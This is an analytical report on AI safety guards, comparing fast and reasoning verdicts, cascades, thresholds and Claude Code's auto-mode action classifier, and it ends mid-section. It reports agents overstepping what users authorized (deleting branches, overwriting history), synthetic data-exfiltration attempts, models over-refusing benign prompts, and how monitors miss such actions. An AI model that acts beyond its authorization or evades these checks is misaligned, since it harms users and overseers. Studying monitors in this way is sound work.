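Between 70 and 97 percent of prompts kept the same label when the team switched thinking on, depending on the model and on whether the prompts were harmful or benign. These are raw rates, so some of the agreement may be due to chance. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B refused about 6 percent of the benign prompts. If it refused 10 percent without thinking, and the two sets of refusals were independent, about 85 percent of the labels would still match.

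With thinking, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3 and Phi-4 answered more harmful requests but also refused fewer benign ones, while GPT-OSS-20B refused more of both. If thinking had helped the models tell harmful requests from benign ones, they would have refused more of the former and fewer of the latter, but none of the four did both. The effect looks more like a change in the threshold for refusing than an improvement in judgment.

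One possible reason so few labels changed is that a model is already inclined to refuse or comply before it writes anything. To test this, Ri and colleagues trained a linear probe on each model's internal state at the first thinking token to predict whether the final answer would be a refusal. They tested the probe only on prompts it hadn't been trained on.

Given a random refusal and a random compliance, the probe scored the refusal higher 84 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on refusals and on compliances, was 76 to 88 percent. A similar probe that used only the text of the first token did little better than chance. The signal was weak through most of the user's request and strengthened sharply at the end of the input.

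The probe predicts the outcome after thinking. The team never used it to predict whether the model would have refused with thinking off, so it doesn't measure how often the two verdicts differ. The probe also made errors, so thinking may still affect the outcome on some prompts. But two further tests suggest that once thinking has started, it rarely changes the outcome.

The team cut off each piece of reasoning after 20 percent of its length and sampled eight answers from that point. They scored how much the answers varied on a scale where 0 means all eight agreed and 1 means an even split between refusal and compliance. The average score was below 0.2 for every model. For comparison, a 95-to-5 split would score 0.19. Forcing the models to keep thinking past their natural stopping point also made little difference.

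Second, they looked for places where the reasoning switched between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance. Only 15 to 34 percent of the reasoning texts contained such a switch. The team sampled 100 answers from just before each switch and 100 from just after it. In 71 to 92 percent of cases, the switch had no statistically significant effect on the share of refusals. About three quarters of the switches came when at least 95 percent of the answers already had the same outcome, either refusal or compliance.

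Results from other experiments conflict on whether thinking makes a model safer or riskier. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) tested Qwen3 models on 2,000 harmful prompts and found that thinking raised the share of harmful answers at every size, most of all in the largest. This fits the Princeton result for Qwen3-8B, but both teams drew these prompts from WildJailbreak, so the support is only partly independent. *SafeRBench* (2025), which also switched thinking on and off in Qwen3, found that thinking made the smallest and largest models riskier but the mid-sized ones safer. The prompts and the measures of harm differed, which may explain the conflict. An operator can't tell whether reasoning will make a model stricter or more lenient without testing that model.

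### Moral judgments and other verdicts

The Princeton models are fairly small. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) compared instant and thinking modes in five larger or more recent models on 100 moral scenarios, such as whether to divert a runaway trolley. Each model judged every scenario three times in each mode, and the majority answer counted as its verdict for that mode.

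The paper's headline figures are values of *Krippendorff's alpha*, a relative of kappa that works with more than two judges. Alpha was 0.78 in instant mode and 0.79 in thinking mode. Both numbers measure how far the five models agreed with one another. They can't show how often a model agreed with itself across modes, since verdicts can change in ways that leave the overall level of agreement the same. The paper reports those changes separately:

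| Model | Verdicts that changed with thinking | Average reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 33 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1% | 532 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6% | 84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8% | 912 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 9% | 2,639 |

These rates are barely above the variation between repeated runs. When Madur repeated a single setting three times, the verdict varied on zero to seven of the 100 scenarios. The lowest rates may also reflect a weak comparison, because Claude wrote hardly any reasoning and Gemini's "instant" setting minimizes thinking without turning it off.

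Most of the changes came from scenarios where the models had disagreed in instant mode. All five models agreed in that mode on 79 of the scenarios, and only four verdicts changed there, unless all five models switched together on some scenario. The table implies about 25 changes in total, so roughly 21 must have come from the other 21 scenarios. About 20 percent of verdicts therefore changed where the models had disagreed, compared with 1 percent where they had agreed. Some of this gap is expected, because chance variation is most likely to change verdicts in the disputed scenarios.

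Between the two modes, each model changed the ethical theory it named as the basis for its verdict more often than it changed the verdict itself. The theory changed in 9 to 19 percent of scenarios, depending on the model. Matching verdicts are therefore weak evidence that the reasons match.

Neither experiment used a model as a guard. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) came closer by having one small model, Qwen3-4B, choose the better of two answers, once with thinking on and once with it off. The two modes chose differently on 8.9 percent of the safety questions, 4.5 percent of ordinary chat questions and 26.5 percent of difficult ones. The team used random sampling in both modes and didn't report how often each mode disagreed with itself across repeated runs, so some of the 8.9 percent is probably noise.

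Chegini and colleagues give part of a two-by-two table comparing a Llama model's safety labels with and without reasoning. The model wrongly flagged 1,095 safe texts without reasoning, and it cleared 705 of them when it reasoned but wrongly flagged 63 others.

### The disagreements that a cascade hides

All of these experiments ran both modes on every case, but a deployed cascade doesn't run the slow mode on cases the fast mode lets through. It therefore records a disagreement only when the fast mode flags a case and the slow mode clears it.

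If the fast path in the traffic example escalates every request it labels unsafe, the slow path receives 486 of the 10,000 requests and clears 302 of them, and the operator has a record of those disagreements. The other 9,514 requests have only the fast path's "safe" label. The slow path would have flagged 104 of them, but the records would be the same if it would have flagged none or 1,000. The operator can therefore calculate what share of the fast path's flags the slow path overturns, but not the raw disagreement rate or kappa.

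Most traffic can skip the second check, as it did in Anthropic's cascade. *Filter-And-Refine* (2025) describes a video-moderation cascade whose first stage kept 97.5 percent of traffic from needing the second. This isn't a disagreement rate, which would also require the slower classifier's verdicts on the content that skipped it. Published disagreement rates for live traffic seem scarce, though operators may have measured them privately. SingGuard's hybrid mode never reviews a confident verdict, safe or unsafe, so it can hide disagreements in both directions.

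In the example, sending a random sample of 1,000 passed requests to the slow path would turn up about 11 disagreements, which would put the hidden total between about 50 and 190. But only five of the 104 hidden disagreements are harmful requests that the slow path would have caught, so the sample would more likely than not contain none of them. The operator could improve the odds of finding one by sampling more heavily from requests that scored just below the threshold, and would then give each of those less weight in the estimate.

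The slow path's labels on the sample also need checking, since the other 99 hidden disagreements are its false alarms. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes one way to do this. A platform uses a language model to label sampled posts and videos, with a short reason for each label, and uses the labels to estimate how much content breaks its rules. Before the platform relies on the estimate for a policy, its staff compare the model's labels with the majority verdict of three human reviewers. They repeat the comparison periodically in case the content, the policy or the model has changed.

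## Whether the reasoned verdict is the better one

When the two paths disagree, most people would probably trust the slower, reasoned verdict and treat the fast one as a first guess that it corrects. Suppose a user asks, "How do I shoot a wedding in low light?" A guard that answers in a single pass may flag the question because of the word "shoot", while one that first writes out what the user wants will probably classify it as a question about photography.

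Reasoning helps a lot with some kinds of cases, but two predictions that follow from that view do not hold in general. The first is that the reasoned verdict is usually correct when the labels differ. The second is that the slow path catches more of the harmful cases when an operator sets both paths to the same false positive rate.

### Recall at strict thresholds

Chegini and colleagues, mainly at Apple, published a large test of this in October 2025 and presented it at the EACL conference in March 2026. They gave models two tasks. In safety classification, the model judged whether a request or an answer was unsafe. In hallucination detection, it received a question, a passage and an answer, and judged whether the passage supported the answer. An unsupported answer counted as a positive.

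Five of the models were general-purpose Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and no special training for either task. Three were reasoning models: QwQ-32B, K2-Think and a smaller model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. For the safety task, the team also fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on the GuardReasoner data. For hallucination detection, they used two existing fine-tuned models, both called Lynx.

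Each model judged every text with and without reasoning. The general-purpose models reasoned only when prompted to. The reasoning models reason by default, so the team turned this off by starting each model's output with an empty reasoning block. In both modes, the score came from the probabilities of the two label words. In a check on one Qwen model, these two words together had more than 99 percent of the probability on average.

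These are the safety results for five of the nine models, averaged over nine test sets:

| Model | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Recall at 1% false positives, without | Recall at 1% false positives, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, fine-tuned | 76.9% | 80.6% | 40.0% | 13.8% |
| Llama 8B, not fine-tuned | 80.0% | 77.7% | 31.8% | 29.5% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 80.5% | 81.8% | 36.1% | 24.1% |
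| QwQ-32B | 80.4% | 80.6% | 31.7% | 8.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled | 81.9% | 80.2% | 39.9% | 22.3% |

Reasoning raised average accuracy in seven of the nine models but lowered recall at a 1 percent false positive rate in all nine. In hallucination detection, it raised accuracy in nine of ten models and lowered recall at the same false positive rate in all ten. The recall gap narrows as the allowed false positive rate rises, but at 5 percent the fine-tuned safety model still caught 62.6 percent of harmful texts without reasoning and 46.0 percent with it.

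This pattern has exceptions, although Chegini and colleagues describe it as holding for all models and datasets. On the AegisSafetyTest test set, for example, K2-Think caught 40.9 percent of harmful texts with reasoning and 28.4 percent without, at the same 1 percent limit. The averages all show the pattern, but results on an operator's own traffic might not.

The gains in accuracy also need careful interpretation, because accuracy depends on the threshold. Given one harmful and one harmless text at random, the fine-tuned model scored the harmful one higher 88.4 percent of the time without reasoning and 85.5 percent of the time with it. So the fast path was better at ranking the texts even though its labels were less accurate. The contrast was sharper on OpenAI's moderation test set, where the fast path's accuracy was only 66.6 percent, against 81.4 percent with reasoning, but it ranked 95.0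 percent of pairs correctly, against 92.1 percent. The default threshold of 0.5 evidently suited the fast path poorly on that set, and an operator could probably have recovered much of the lost accuracy by moving it.

### How reasoning makes errors look certain

Reasoning pushes the fine-tuned model's scores towards 0 and 1. To find out when this happens, Chegini and colleagues interrupted models after each token of their reasoning, supplied the opening of the answer field and measured the probability of "unsafe".

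In one example, the request was just "Hey, I have a query", and the probability of "unsafe" began near zero. It rose above 90 percent after the model wrote that the request was too vague to judge. It was 99 percent by the end of the reasoning, which mentioned "a precursor to a potentially harmful request" but raised harm only as a possibility.

The team found the same rise on average across false positives from several models. Some of this comes from how they chose the cases. A text counts as a false positive only if its final score is above 0.5, so any that started low had to rise. But the selection doesn't explain why the scores rose to nearly 1 instead of stopping at 0.6 or 0.7.

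Extreme scores wouldn't matter if they kept the texts in the same order. As Na points out, recall at a fixed false positive rate depends only on how the scores rank the texts. Suppose the fast path gives a harmless text 0.6 and a harmful one 0.9, so that a threshold of 0.8 separates them. If reasoning moves both scores to 0.99, no threshold can separate the two texts.

With reasoning, the fine-tuned model lost so much of the ranking that its scores were only slightly better than random at telling correct flags from false alarms. At the default threshold, it flagged 76.9 percent of harmful texts and 15.3 percent of harmless ones. Reducing false positives to 1 percent means raising the threshold until about 14 of every 15 false alarms are gone. If the scores of flagged texts carried no information about which flags were correct, the same share of correct flags would go too, and recall would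 fall to about 5 percent. It actually fell to 13.8 percent.

On one set of answers, HarmBench, the model flagged 89.0 percent of harmful texts by default but only 0.4 percent when the false positive rate had to stay below 5 percent. Either the highest scores belonged mostly to harmless texts, or so many texts had nearly the same top score that no threshold could separate them.

Chegini and colleagues tried several remedies that change only the prompt. They told QwQ-32B to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90 percent certain, which raised its reasoned recall on ToxicChat from 21.5 to 40.1 percent at the 1 percent limit. K2-Think improved from 35.9 to 55.0 percent. The fast mode still generally did better.

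They also had a Llama model list reasons for both labels before choosing, much as the dual-hypothesis guards do. This raised recall on AegisSafetyTest from 15.9 to about 21 percent, still below the 44.0 percent it reached without any reasoning. The experiment used one test set and one model that wasn't trained to argue both sides, so it is weak evidence about guards built to do so. But it suggests that one-sided arguments aren't the only problem.

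A guard that explains its verdicts can also give its confidence as a number, which an operator might hope to use instead of the token probability. This worked badly with QwQ-32B. Recall at the 1 percent limit using stated confidence averaged 15.5 percent with reasoning and 10.0 percent without it, compared with 30.6 percent using the fast path's token probability in the same experiment. On three of the nine test sets, stated confidence caught nothing in either mode. One likely reason is that models give only a few different confidence values, so the operator has few thresholds to choose from.

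### Which verdict was right when they differed

The averages above compare the two modes over all texts. An operator with two conflicting labels would find it more useful to know how often each mode was right when the two disagreed. Because there are only two possible labels, exactly one mode matches the benchmark's answer in each of these cases.

Chegini and colleagues published the necessary counts for two models, and used the Llama model without fine-tuning to explain how reasoning improves accuracy. On safe texts, reasoning cleared 705 of that model's 1,095 false alarms and added only 63. The same diagram shows that, without reasoning, the model caught 3,854 unsafe texts and missed 1,694. With reasoning, it missed 998 of the unsafe texts it had caught before and caught 45 that it had missed.

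Reasoning therefore corrected 750 labels and spoiled 1,061. The model's accuracy fell from 80.0 to 77.7 percent, so the example that is supposed to explain the improvement comes from a model that got worse. The same calculation for the other published counts gives a mixed result:

| Model and task | Texts on which the labels differed | Reasoned label correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, safety | 1,811 of 14,022 | 41% |
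| Qwen2.5 14B, safety | 1,418 of 14,022 | 62% |
| Llama 8B, hallucination | 2,823 of 14,878 | 65% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, hallucination | 1,788 of 14,878 | 56% |

These percentages depend heavily on how common harmful texts are. About 40 percent of the texts in the safety comparison were harmful. Suppose the Llama model behaved the same way on 10,000 requests, of which only 100 were harmful. Reasoning would remove about 824 false alarms and add 74. It would also miss 18 harmful requests that the model caught without reasoning, and catch one that it had missed. The reasoned label would then be right in 90 percent of disagreements instead of 41 percent.

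That 90 percent is high because there are so many false alarms to clear. The fast path caught only about 69 of the 100 harmful requests, and reasoning missed 18 of those, about a quarter. The figure also doesn't measure how serious those misses are, so it doesn't show that the slow path should always win.

On the safety task, reasoning made both models flag fewer texts. The Llama model's false positive rate fell from 12.9 to 5.3 percent, and its recall from 69.5 to 52.3 percent. Raising the fast path's threshold would have a similar effect. With the threshold set to allow 5 percent false positives, the fast path caught 57.4 percent of harmful texts, slightly more than the slow path did at about the same false positive rate. This comparison slightly favors the fast path, because the team set its threshold separately for each test set using the correct labels.

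The Qwen model's reasoned label was right in 62 percent of disagreements, but most of reasoning's effect on the safety labels could have come from moving the threshold, without any reasoning. With reasoning, the model caught 71.7 percent of harmful texts at a false positive rate of 11.3 percent. Without reasoning, it caught 62.3 percent at a false positive rate of 5 percent and 77.9 percent at 15 percent. The reasoned result lies roughly on the line between those two points. The Princeton experiment on refusals supports the same conclusion.

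### Averaging the two scores

An operator who can run both paths can combine their scores instead of choosing one. Chegini and colleagues also averaged the scores with and without reasoning. This can help when the two paths make different mistakes. Suppose a harmless text and a harmful text both score 0.99 with reasoning, but the fast path gives the harmless one 0.40 and the harmful one 0.85. The averages are about 0.70 and 0.92, so a threshold can separate the texts, which it couldn't do using the reasoned scores alone.

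Averaging the two modes worked well for hallucination detection. QwQ-32B's recall at 1 percent false positives was 39.2 percent with reasoning, 51.8 percent without and 58.0 percent with the average. For the distilled DeepSeek model, the figures were 35.0, 51.3 and 55.9 percent. In both models the average also kept the higher accuracy of the reasoned mode. On the DROP test set, however, the DeepSeek model's recall was 14.6 percent with reasoning and 8.0 percent with the average.

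On safety, the average did little for recall at the strict limit. The team reported it for the five general-purpose models:

| Model | Recall at 1% false positives, without reasoning | With the averaged score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 21.7% | 20.0% |
| Llama 8B | 31.8% | 31.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 33.5% | 34.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 32.6% | 33.9% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 36.1% | 33.0% |

Three models improved by about a point or less, and two got worse. The average still gave the best accuracy of the three options in three of the models, so an operator who wants one set of scores for both loose and strict thresholds would benefit from it. An operator who only works at the strict limit would run the extra reasoning and get roughly the fast path's result. The team didn't report averaging for the fine-tuned safety model, where reasoning had reduced performance the most.

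### A small classifier that keeps up

If reasoning adds so little on familiar safety categories, a much smaller model that never reasons should do about as well. In June 2026, Na built LeanGuard, an *encoder* with 395 million parameters. An encoder reads the whole text at once and scores a fixed set of labels instead of generating text. Na trained it on the GuardReasoner data with the reasoning removed.

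LeanGuard's average F1 was 82.90, compared with 82.05 for GuardReasoner's 1-billion-parameter model and 82.50 for its 3-billion-parameter model. The difference was far larger at a strict threshold of 1 percent false positives, where LeanGuard's recall was 44.8 percent and the reasoning guard's was 10.1 percent. The Apple team independently found a similar gap within a single fine-tuned model, using much the same training data.

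LeanGuard differs from GuardReasoner in its architecture and earlier training, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of reasoning. Na concedes this and claims only that a small encoder is good enough. In a cleaner test, one Llama model scored almost exactly the same with and without reasoning in its training data. With T5, an older model, the label-only version scored 7 points higher, but T5 may just be bad at writing long chains of reasoning.

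Na also argues that LeanGuard is more robust. When Na corrupted 30 percent of the training labels, LeanGuard's F1 fell from 83.04 to 80.56. The drop is small, but the only other model in the experiment was a label-only T5, so the result can't show that a reasoning guard trained on the same corrupted labels would do worse.

Na proposes that reasoning changes so little because the guard's verdict is set before it starts to write. When Na had the reasoning guard generate its reasoning again several times, the majority verdict changed on only about 5 percent of inputs. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because it compares reasoned verdicts only with one another. A guard whose reasoning reliably overturned its initial verdict would also give the same answer each time.

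A linear probe on the guard's internal state gives more direct support. Its average estimate that a text was harmful was about 0.67 both near the start of the reasoning and at the verdict. This seems to conflict with the Apple experiment, where one request's score went from near zero to 99 percent. But the Apple team looked only at false positives, where scores are most likely to change, and an average over all texts can stay flat even when a few scores change a lot.

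OpenAI sells no encoder of this kind, but it reports the same finding. Its *Technical Report* (2025) on gpt-oss-safeguard acknowledges again that trained classifiers can still do better, and adds that they may be the better choice for "more complex risks". This may be surprising, since complex risks seem to call for reasoning. Perhaps thousands of examples convey distinctions that are hard to put into a written policy. The report gives no scores for these classifiers, so the size of their advantage is unknown.

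OpenAI's published scores show that applying several policies at once is hard even for models that reason. In an internal test, a text counted as correct only if the model gave the right label under every policy in the prompt. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model was correct on 46.3 percent of texts and the smaller one on 43.6 percent. The general-purpose models they came from, which also reason, scored about 32 percent. Training specifically to apply policies thus raised scores by roughly 12 to 14 percentage points, but more than half of the texts still had at least one wrong label.

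### Rules supplied at run time

Nearly all of these results come from benchmarks with familiar categories of harm, such as violence, drugs and hate speech. Models see many examples of these categories in training and may recognize them without reasoning. Most comparisons of guards share this limitation. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, which NVIDIA supported, compared many guards on 7,232 requests and tested some of the guards with reasoning both on and off. All the requests came from three public test sets with fixed labels, and the article recommends that future benchmarks test policies supplied at run time.

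The best evidence for reasoning comes from tests of this kind that Alibaba's team ran for *YuFeng-XGuard*. In the first, an online shop adds new rules to the prompt, such as a ban on selling certain restricted goods. One request asks for three selling points for a mousetrap, stressing that it can catch weasels. No ordinary safety policy would prohibit that, but the shop's new rule covers wildlife and hunting tools, so the guard has to connect the request to a rule it has only just received. In the second test, the prompt widens or narrows an existing category, so a text the guard would normally pass may now break the rules, or vice versa.

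The team compared its own guard with gpt-oss-safeguard and with Qwen3, with thinking on and off. The F1 scores were:

| Model | New rules | Changed categories |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no thinking | 49 | 7 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 92 | 71 |
| Qwen3-32B, no thinking | 81 | 66 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 95 | 77 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 77 | 67 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 91 | 75 |

Thinking raised the smaller Qwen model's score on new rules from 49 to 92, a far bigger gain than any in the tests on familiar categories. The larger Qwen model gained 14 points. Its score without thinking was already 81, which suggests that a bigger model can do in a single pass some of the reasoning that a smaller one has to write out.

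Part of the 43-point gain may again come from a difference in thresholds. Without thinking, Qwen3-8B caught only 32 percent of the violations, but 99 percent of its flags were correct. A lower threshold might therefore have caught many more violations with few added false flags. The team reported only one setting, so nobody can tell how much of the gap a lower threshold would have closed.

The scores for changed categories are harder to interpret. Without thinking, Qwen3-8B flagged almost none of the violations. With thinking, it caught 96 percent, but only 56 percent of its flags were correct. If half the test cases were violations, a guard that flagged everything would score 67, the same as gpt-oss-safeguard and only 4 points below Qwen3-8B with thinking. On that assumption, thinking made Qwen3-8B flag far more texts but made it only slightly better at identifying which ones the changed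 rule covered.

YuFeng-XGuard complicates the case for reasoning. It has the same size and base architecture as Qwen3-8B and gives its verdict in the first token, yet it scored 91 and 75. Its training probably explains this. Alibaba's team had a larger model write rules for existing texts, including rules that reversed the original label. For a harmless text, the model might write a rule that bans that kind of text. A guard trained on such pairs can't rely on whether a text looks dangerous and has to use the rule in the prompt. YuFeng-XGuard seems to have learned to apply a new rule in one pass, which Qwen3-8B could do only by writing out its reasoning.

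Alibaba's team designed both the guard and the tests, probably with similar rules in mind, so YuFeng-XGuard may do worse on rules written by someone else. That objection doesn't apply to the two Qwen modes, which had no special preparation. But reasoning doesn't always help with an operator's own rules. NVIDIA's newer guard did better with reasoning under one custom policy and worse under another.

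The kind of training matters on familiar categories, too. In a separate experiment, *YuFeng-XGuard* compared two versions of its guard, one trained to imitate written examples and one given further training that rewarded correct labels. The first version did slightly worse on all eight groups of tests when it explained before deciding. With the extra training, explaining first did better than deciding first on six of the eight. Most of the differences were less than a point, but on multilingual requests the extra training raised the score for explaining first from 74.19 to 79.34, almost 3 points above the score for deciding first. Reasoning learned only by imitation may look right without helping the model decide, so some of the poor results for reasoning guards may come from their training.

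### Cases that depend on context

Hallucination detection gives another kind of evidence, because the model has to compare an answer with a particular passage and can't rely on general knowledge of what is dangerous. Reasoning made the largest difference where that comparison takes several steps. It raised QwQ-32B's accuracy from 54.7 to 80.4 percent on DROP, which asks for operations like counting or arithmetic over a paragraph, and from 60.2 to 89.5 percent on FinanceBench, a set of questions about company finances. On PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions, it lowered accuracy from 89.6 to 83.7 percent.

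Some of these gains remained at a stricter threshold. At 5 percent false positives, QwQ-32B caught 53.4 percent of the unsupported answers in FinanceBench with reasoning and 19.0 percent without. On CovidQA, it caught 70.6 percent with reasoning and 26.6 percent without, even at 1 percent false positives. Chegini and colleagues attribute this to the model's low false positive rate on that set, 2.4 percent at the default threshold. There were few confident errors, so the operator could remove most of them without losing many correct flags. On DROP, where the default false positive rate was 31.2 percent, recall at the 1 percent limit was about 7 percent with or without reasoning, despite the large gain in accuracy.

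These results fit Na's prediction that reasoning will help with policies that take several steps to apply, rules that combine conditions, and cases where the guard has to look something up. For familiar categories of harm at a strict false positive rate, a trained fast path is usually more accurate, and an operator who trusts the slow path because it gives reasons will often miss more harm. Reasoning is more likely to be worth the extra time if the rule is new to the model or the answer depends on material in the prompt. The coding agent that set out to delete remote branches is probably such a case, since the guard had to compare the command with what the user had asked for. But none of these experiments tested agents' actions, so an operator would need to test both modes on them at the threshold they intend to use.

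## Which verdict should decide

When the two paths disagree, an operator can follow the fast verdict, follow the slow one, block if either path flags the case, block only if both do, or ask a person. The best rule depends mainly on how common harm is and how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

### Five rules and their errors

The earlier example of 10,000 requests, 100 of them harmful, gives an error count for each rule. Both paths flag the same 85 harmful requests, each flags five more that the other misses, and both miss the last five. Of the 9,900 harmless requests, both flag the same 99, the fast path alone flags 297, and the slow path alone flags another 99.

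| Rule | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The fast path decides | 10 | 396 |
| The slow path decides | 10 | 198 |
| Either path can block | 5 | 495 |
| Both must agree to block | 15 | 99 |
| A person settles disagreements | 5 to 15 | 99 to 495 |

Wherever the paths agree, all five rules have the same outcome. They differ only on the 406 disagreements, 10 of which are harmful. "Either can block" stops all 406, so it has the fewest misses and the most false positives. "Both must agree" lets all 406 through, with the opposite result. For any pair of paths, the false positive rates of these two rules add up to the same total as the rates of the paths themselves:

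$$\text{FPR}_{\text{either}} + \text{FPR}_{\text{both}} = \text{FPR}_{\text{fast}} + \text{FPR}_{\text{slow}}$$

Here that is 5 + 1 = 4 + 2 percent. The same equation holds for miss rates.

The difference between the two rules depends on how much the paths' mistakes overlap. If each path independently missed 10 percent of harmful requests, the "either" rule would miss 1 percent and the "both" rule 19 percent. In the example the mistakes overlap, so the figures are 5 and 15 percent. If the two paths always made the same mistakes, the choice of rule wouldn't matter and the operator could switch one path off.

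The operator can also use the disagreements to choose the rule that does the least harm. The requests that only the slow path flags include 99 harmless ones and five harmful ones, a ratio of about 20 to one. Among those that only the fast path flags, the ratio is about 59 to one. If a miss is less than 20 times as bad as a wrongful block, the operator should let all the disagreements through. If it is between 20 and 59 times as bad, the operator should follow the slow path, and if it is more than 59 times as bad, the operator should block whenever either path flags the request. Following the fast path is never the best rule in this example, unless the operator also counts the cost of running the slow one.

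A reviewer who always judged correctly would get the best figure in both columns, with five misses and 99 wrongful blocks, but only about one in 41 of the cases they reviewed would be harmful. A reviewer who approved everything would turn the rule into "both must agree". The testers in Anthropic's approval experiment, who refused 13.6 percent of dangerous commands, would come close to that result, with about 14 misses.

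### Why a cascade is the "both must agree" rule

In the usual cascade, the slow path reviews only what the fast path flags, so the system blocks a request only if both paths flag it. Its errors are the same as if the operator had run both paths on every request and blocked only those that both flagged.

In the example, the cascade saves computation by running the slow path on 486 requests instead of 10,000. An operator could apply the "either can block" rule by reversing the cascade, so that the slow path reviews only what the fast path passes, but that would need 9,514 slow runs. Because harmful requests are rare, "both must agree" requires by far the least computation of any way to use a slow path. This probably explains its popularity better than any judgment about how serious misses are.

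Under this rule, even a better slow path cannot catch harmful requests that the fast path misses. The fast path in the example misses 10, so a cascade with a perfect slow path would still miss 10. Developers therefore usually set the first stage to flag many more requests than they would if it decided alone.

The equivalence assumes that the slow path gives the same verdict whether or not the fast path has flagged the case. SingGuard's review may not, because the provisional verdict stays in its context. Anthropic's weapons cascade instead averages the scores from both stages, so a very confident probe can override the classifier.

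### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic launched auto mode for Claude Code in March 2026. Most of the agent's actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code automatically allows read-only tools and edits to files inside the project, which users can review through version control. The classifier checks shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. It ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch.

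The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that the agent can't argue for its action. It also removes the output of the agent's tools, where an attacker could have planted instructions. Leaving both in led to worse results on a test set of dangerous actions. Removing the user's messages as well gave the lowest miss rate, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

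The first stage outputs a single token, yes to block or no to allow, under an instruction to "err on the side of blocking". If the output is yes, the same model runs again on the same input, but with a different final instruction, to reason carefully. The agent can act only if one of the stages allows it.

Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data to outsiders, and 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorized.

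| | Wrongly blocked, real traffic | Missed, overeager actions | Missed, synthetic data theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Fast filter, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Assuming all 10,000 real actions were harmless, the fast filter wrongly flagged 850 of them, and the reasoning stage cleared all but 40 of those, or about 95 percent. It cleared a much smaller share of the dangerous actions that the fast filter had caught, about 11 percent of the overeager actions and 4 percent of the data thefts. So for agents' actions, the reasoning stage does distinguish false flags from correct ones.

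A stricter fast filter might have done this too. In the Apple team's safety tests, raising the fast path's threshold often worked at least as well as reasoning. Anthropic doesn't report how many dangerous actions the fast filter would miss on its own at a false positive rate of 0.4 percent, so the table doesn't show how much of the improvement required written reasoning.

The miss rates for overeager actions are also uncertain because they are based on only 52 actions. The increase from 6.6 to 17 percent amounts to five or six more misses, from 3.4 to about nine. The 3.4 is presumably fractional because Anthropic averaged several runs. With nine misses in 52, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. Anthropic also tuned the fast filter on this same set, so 6.6 percent is probably too low.

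In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger, such as a deletion or overwritten history, but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, one user had said "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes), which doesn't mention overwriting the project's history. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier in the session.

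The first stage writes nothing, so Anthropic must have learned this from the second stage's reasoning. It suggests one way reasoning can make a verdict worse. A model looking for reasons to release a flagged action will often find something in a long conversation that resembles permission. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the prompt, but every change did more harm than good.

### How much worse a miss has to be

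Whether the reasoning stage should be able to overrule the fast filter depends on how its benefits compare with the extra misses. Let *p* be the share of actions that are dangerous, and let *c* be the cost of a miss, measured in wrongful blocks. For each action, overruling saves 0.081 × (1 − *p*) wrongful blocks on average, because the false positive rate falls from 8.5 to 0.4 percent. It adds 0.104 × *p* misses, because the miss rate rises from 6.6 to 17 percent. Overruling pays if

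$$c < \frac{0.081\,(1-p)}{0.104\,p}$$

If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the right-hand side is about 780. In 100,000 actions, the reasoning stage would prevent about 8,090 wrongful blocks and let through about 10 additional dangerous actions. The stage is worth having unless one of those dangerous actions does more than about 780 times as much harm as a wrongful block. If one action in 100 is dangerous, that threshold is only about 77.

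A wrongful block in auto mode wastes little time, because the agent receives a reason with the refusal and usually finds another way. Suppose each one delays the user by a minute. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the reasoning stage saves time overall unless the average dangerous action it misses sets the user back more than 13 hours. Restoring a deleted branch from a colleague's copy would take much less time than that, but rebuilding a production database could take much more.

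These figures are rough because the sample is small. At one in 1,000, the break-even point is about 1,600 if reasoning really adds 5 percentage points to the miss rate instead of 10.4, and about 400 if it adds 20. For the synthetic data thefts, where the miss rate rose by only 3.9 points, it is about 2,100.

The calculation treats all of Anthropic's real traffic as harmless, which it probably wasn't. This hardly matters if one action in 1,000 is dangerous. But Anthropic's traffic can't have contained one dangerous action in 100, unless the company removed the dangerous actions before measuring. At that rate, a classifier that catches 83 percent of dangerous actions would have blocked about 83 dangerous actions in 10,000, and auto mode blocked only 40 actions in total. The break-even point of 77 is therefore more relevant to riskier work than to Anthropic's own.

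The average harm from a miss also combines very different accidents, and an operator doesn't have to use one rule for all of them. The reasoning stage's verdict could decide for actions that the user can reverse, while a flag from the fast classifier on a permanent deletion would go to the user even if the reasoning stage cleared it.

The value of auto mode also depends on what it replaces. Anthropic wrote at launch that it was a clear improvement for people who would otherwise turn off all permission checks, but arguably a step back for those who review every action carefully. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), terminal and VS Code sessions start in auto mode on every plan from version 2.1.283 on, so people who want to review every action now have to switch it off.

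### When the request doesn't say what is allowed

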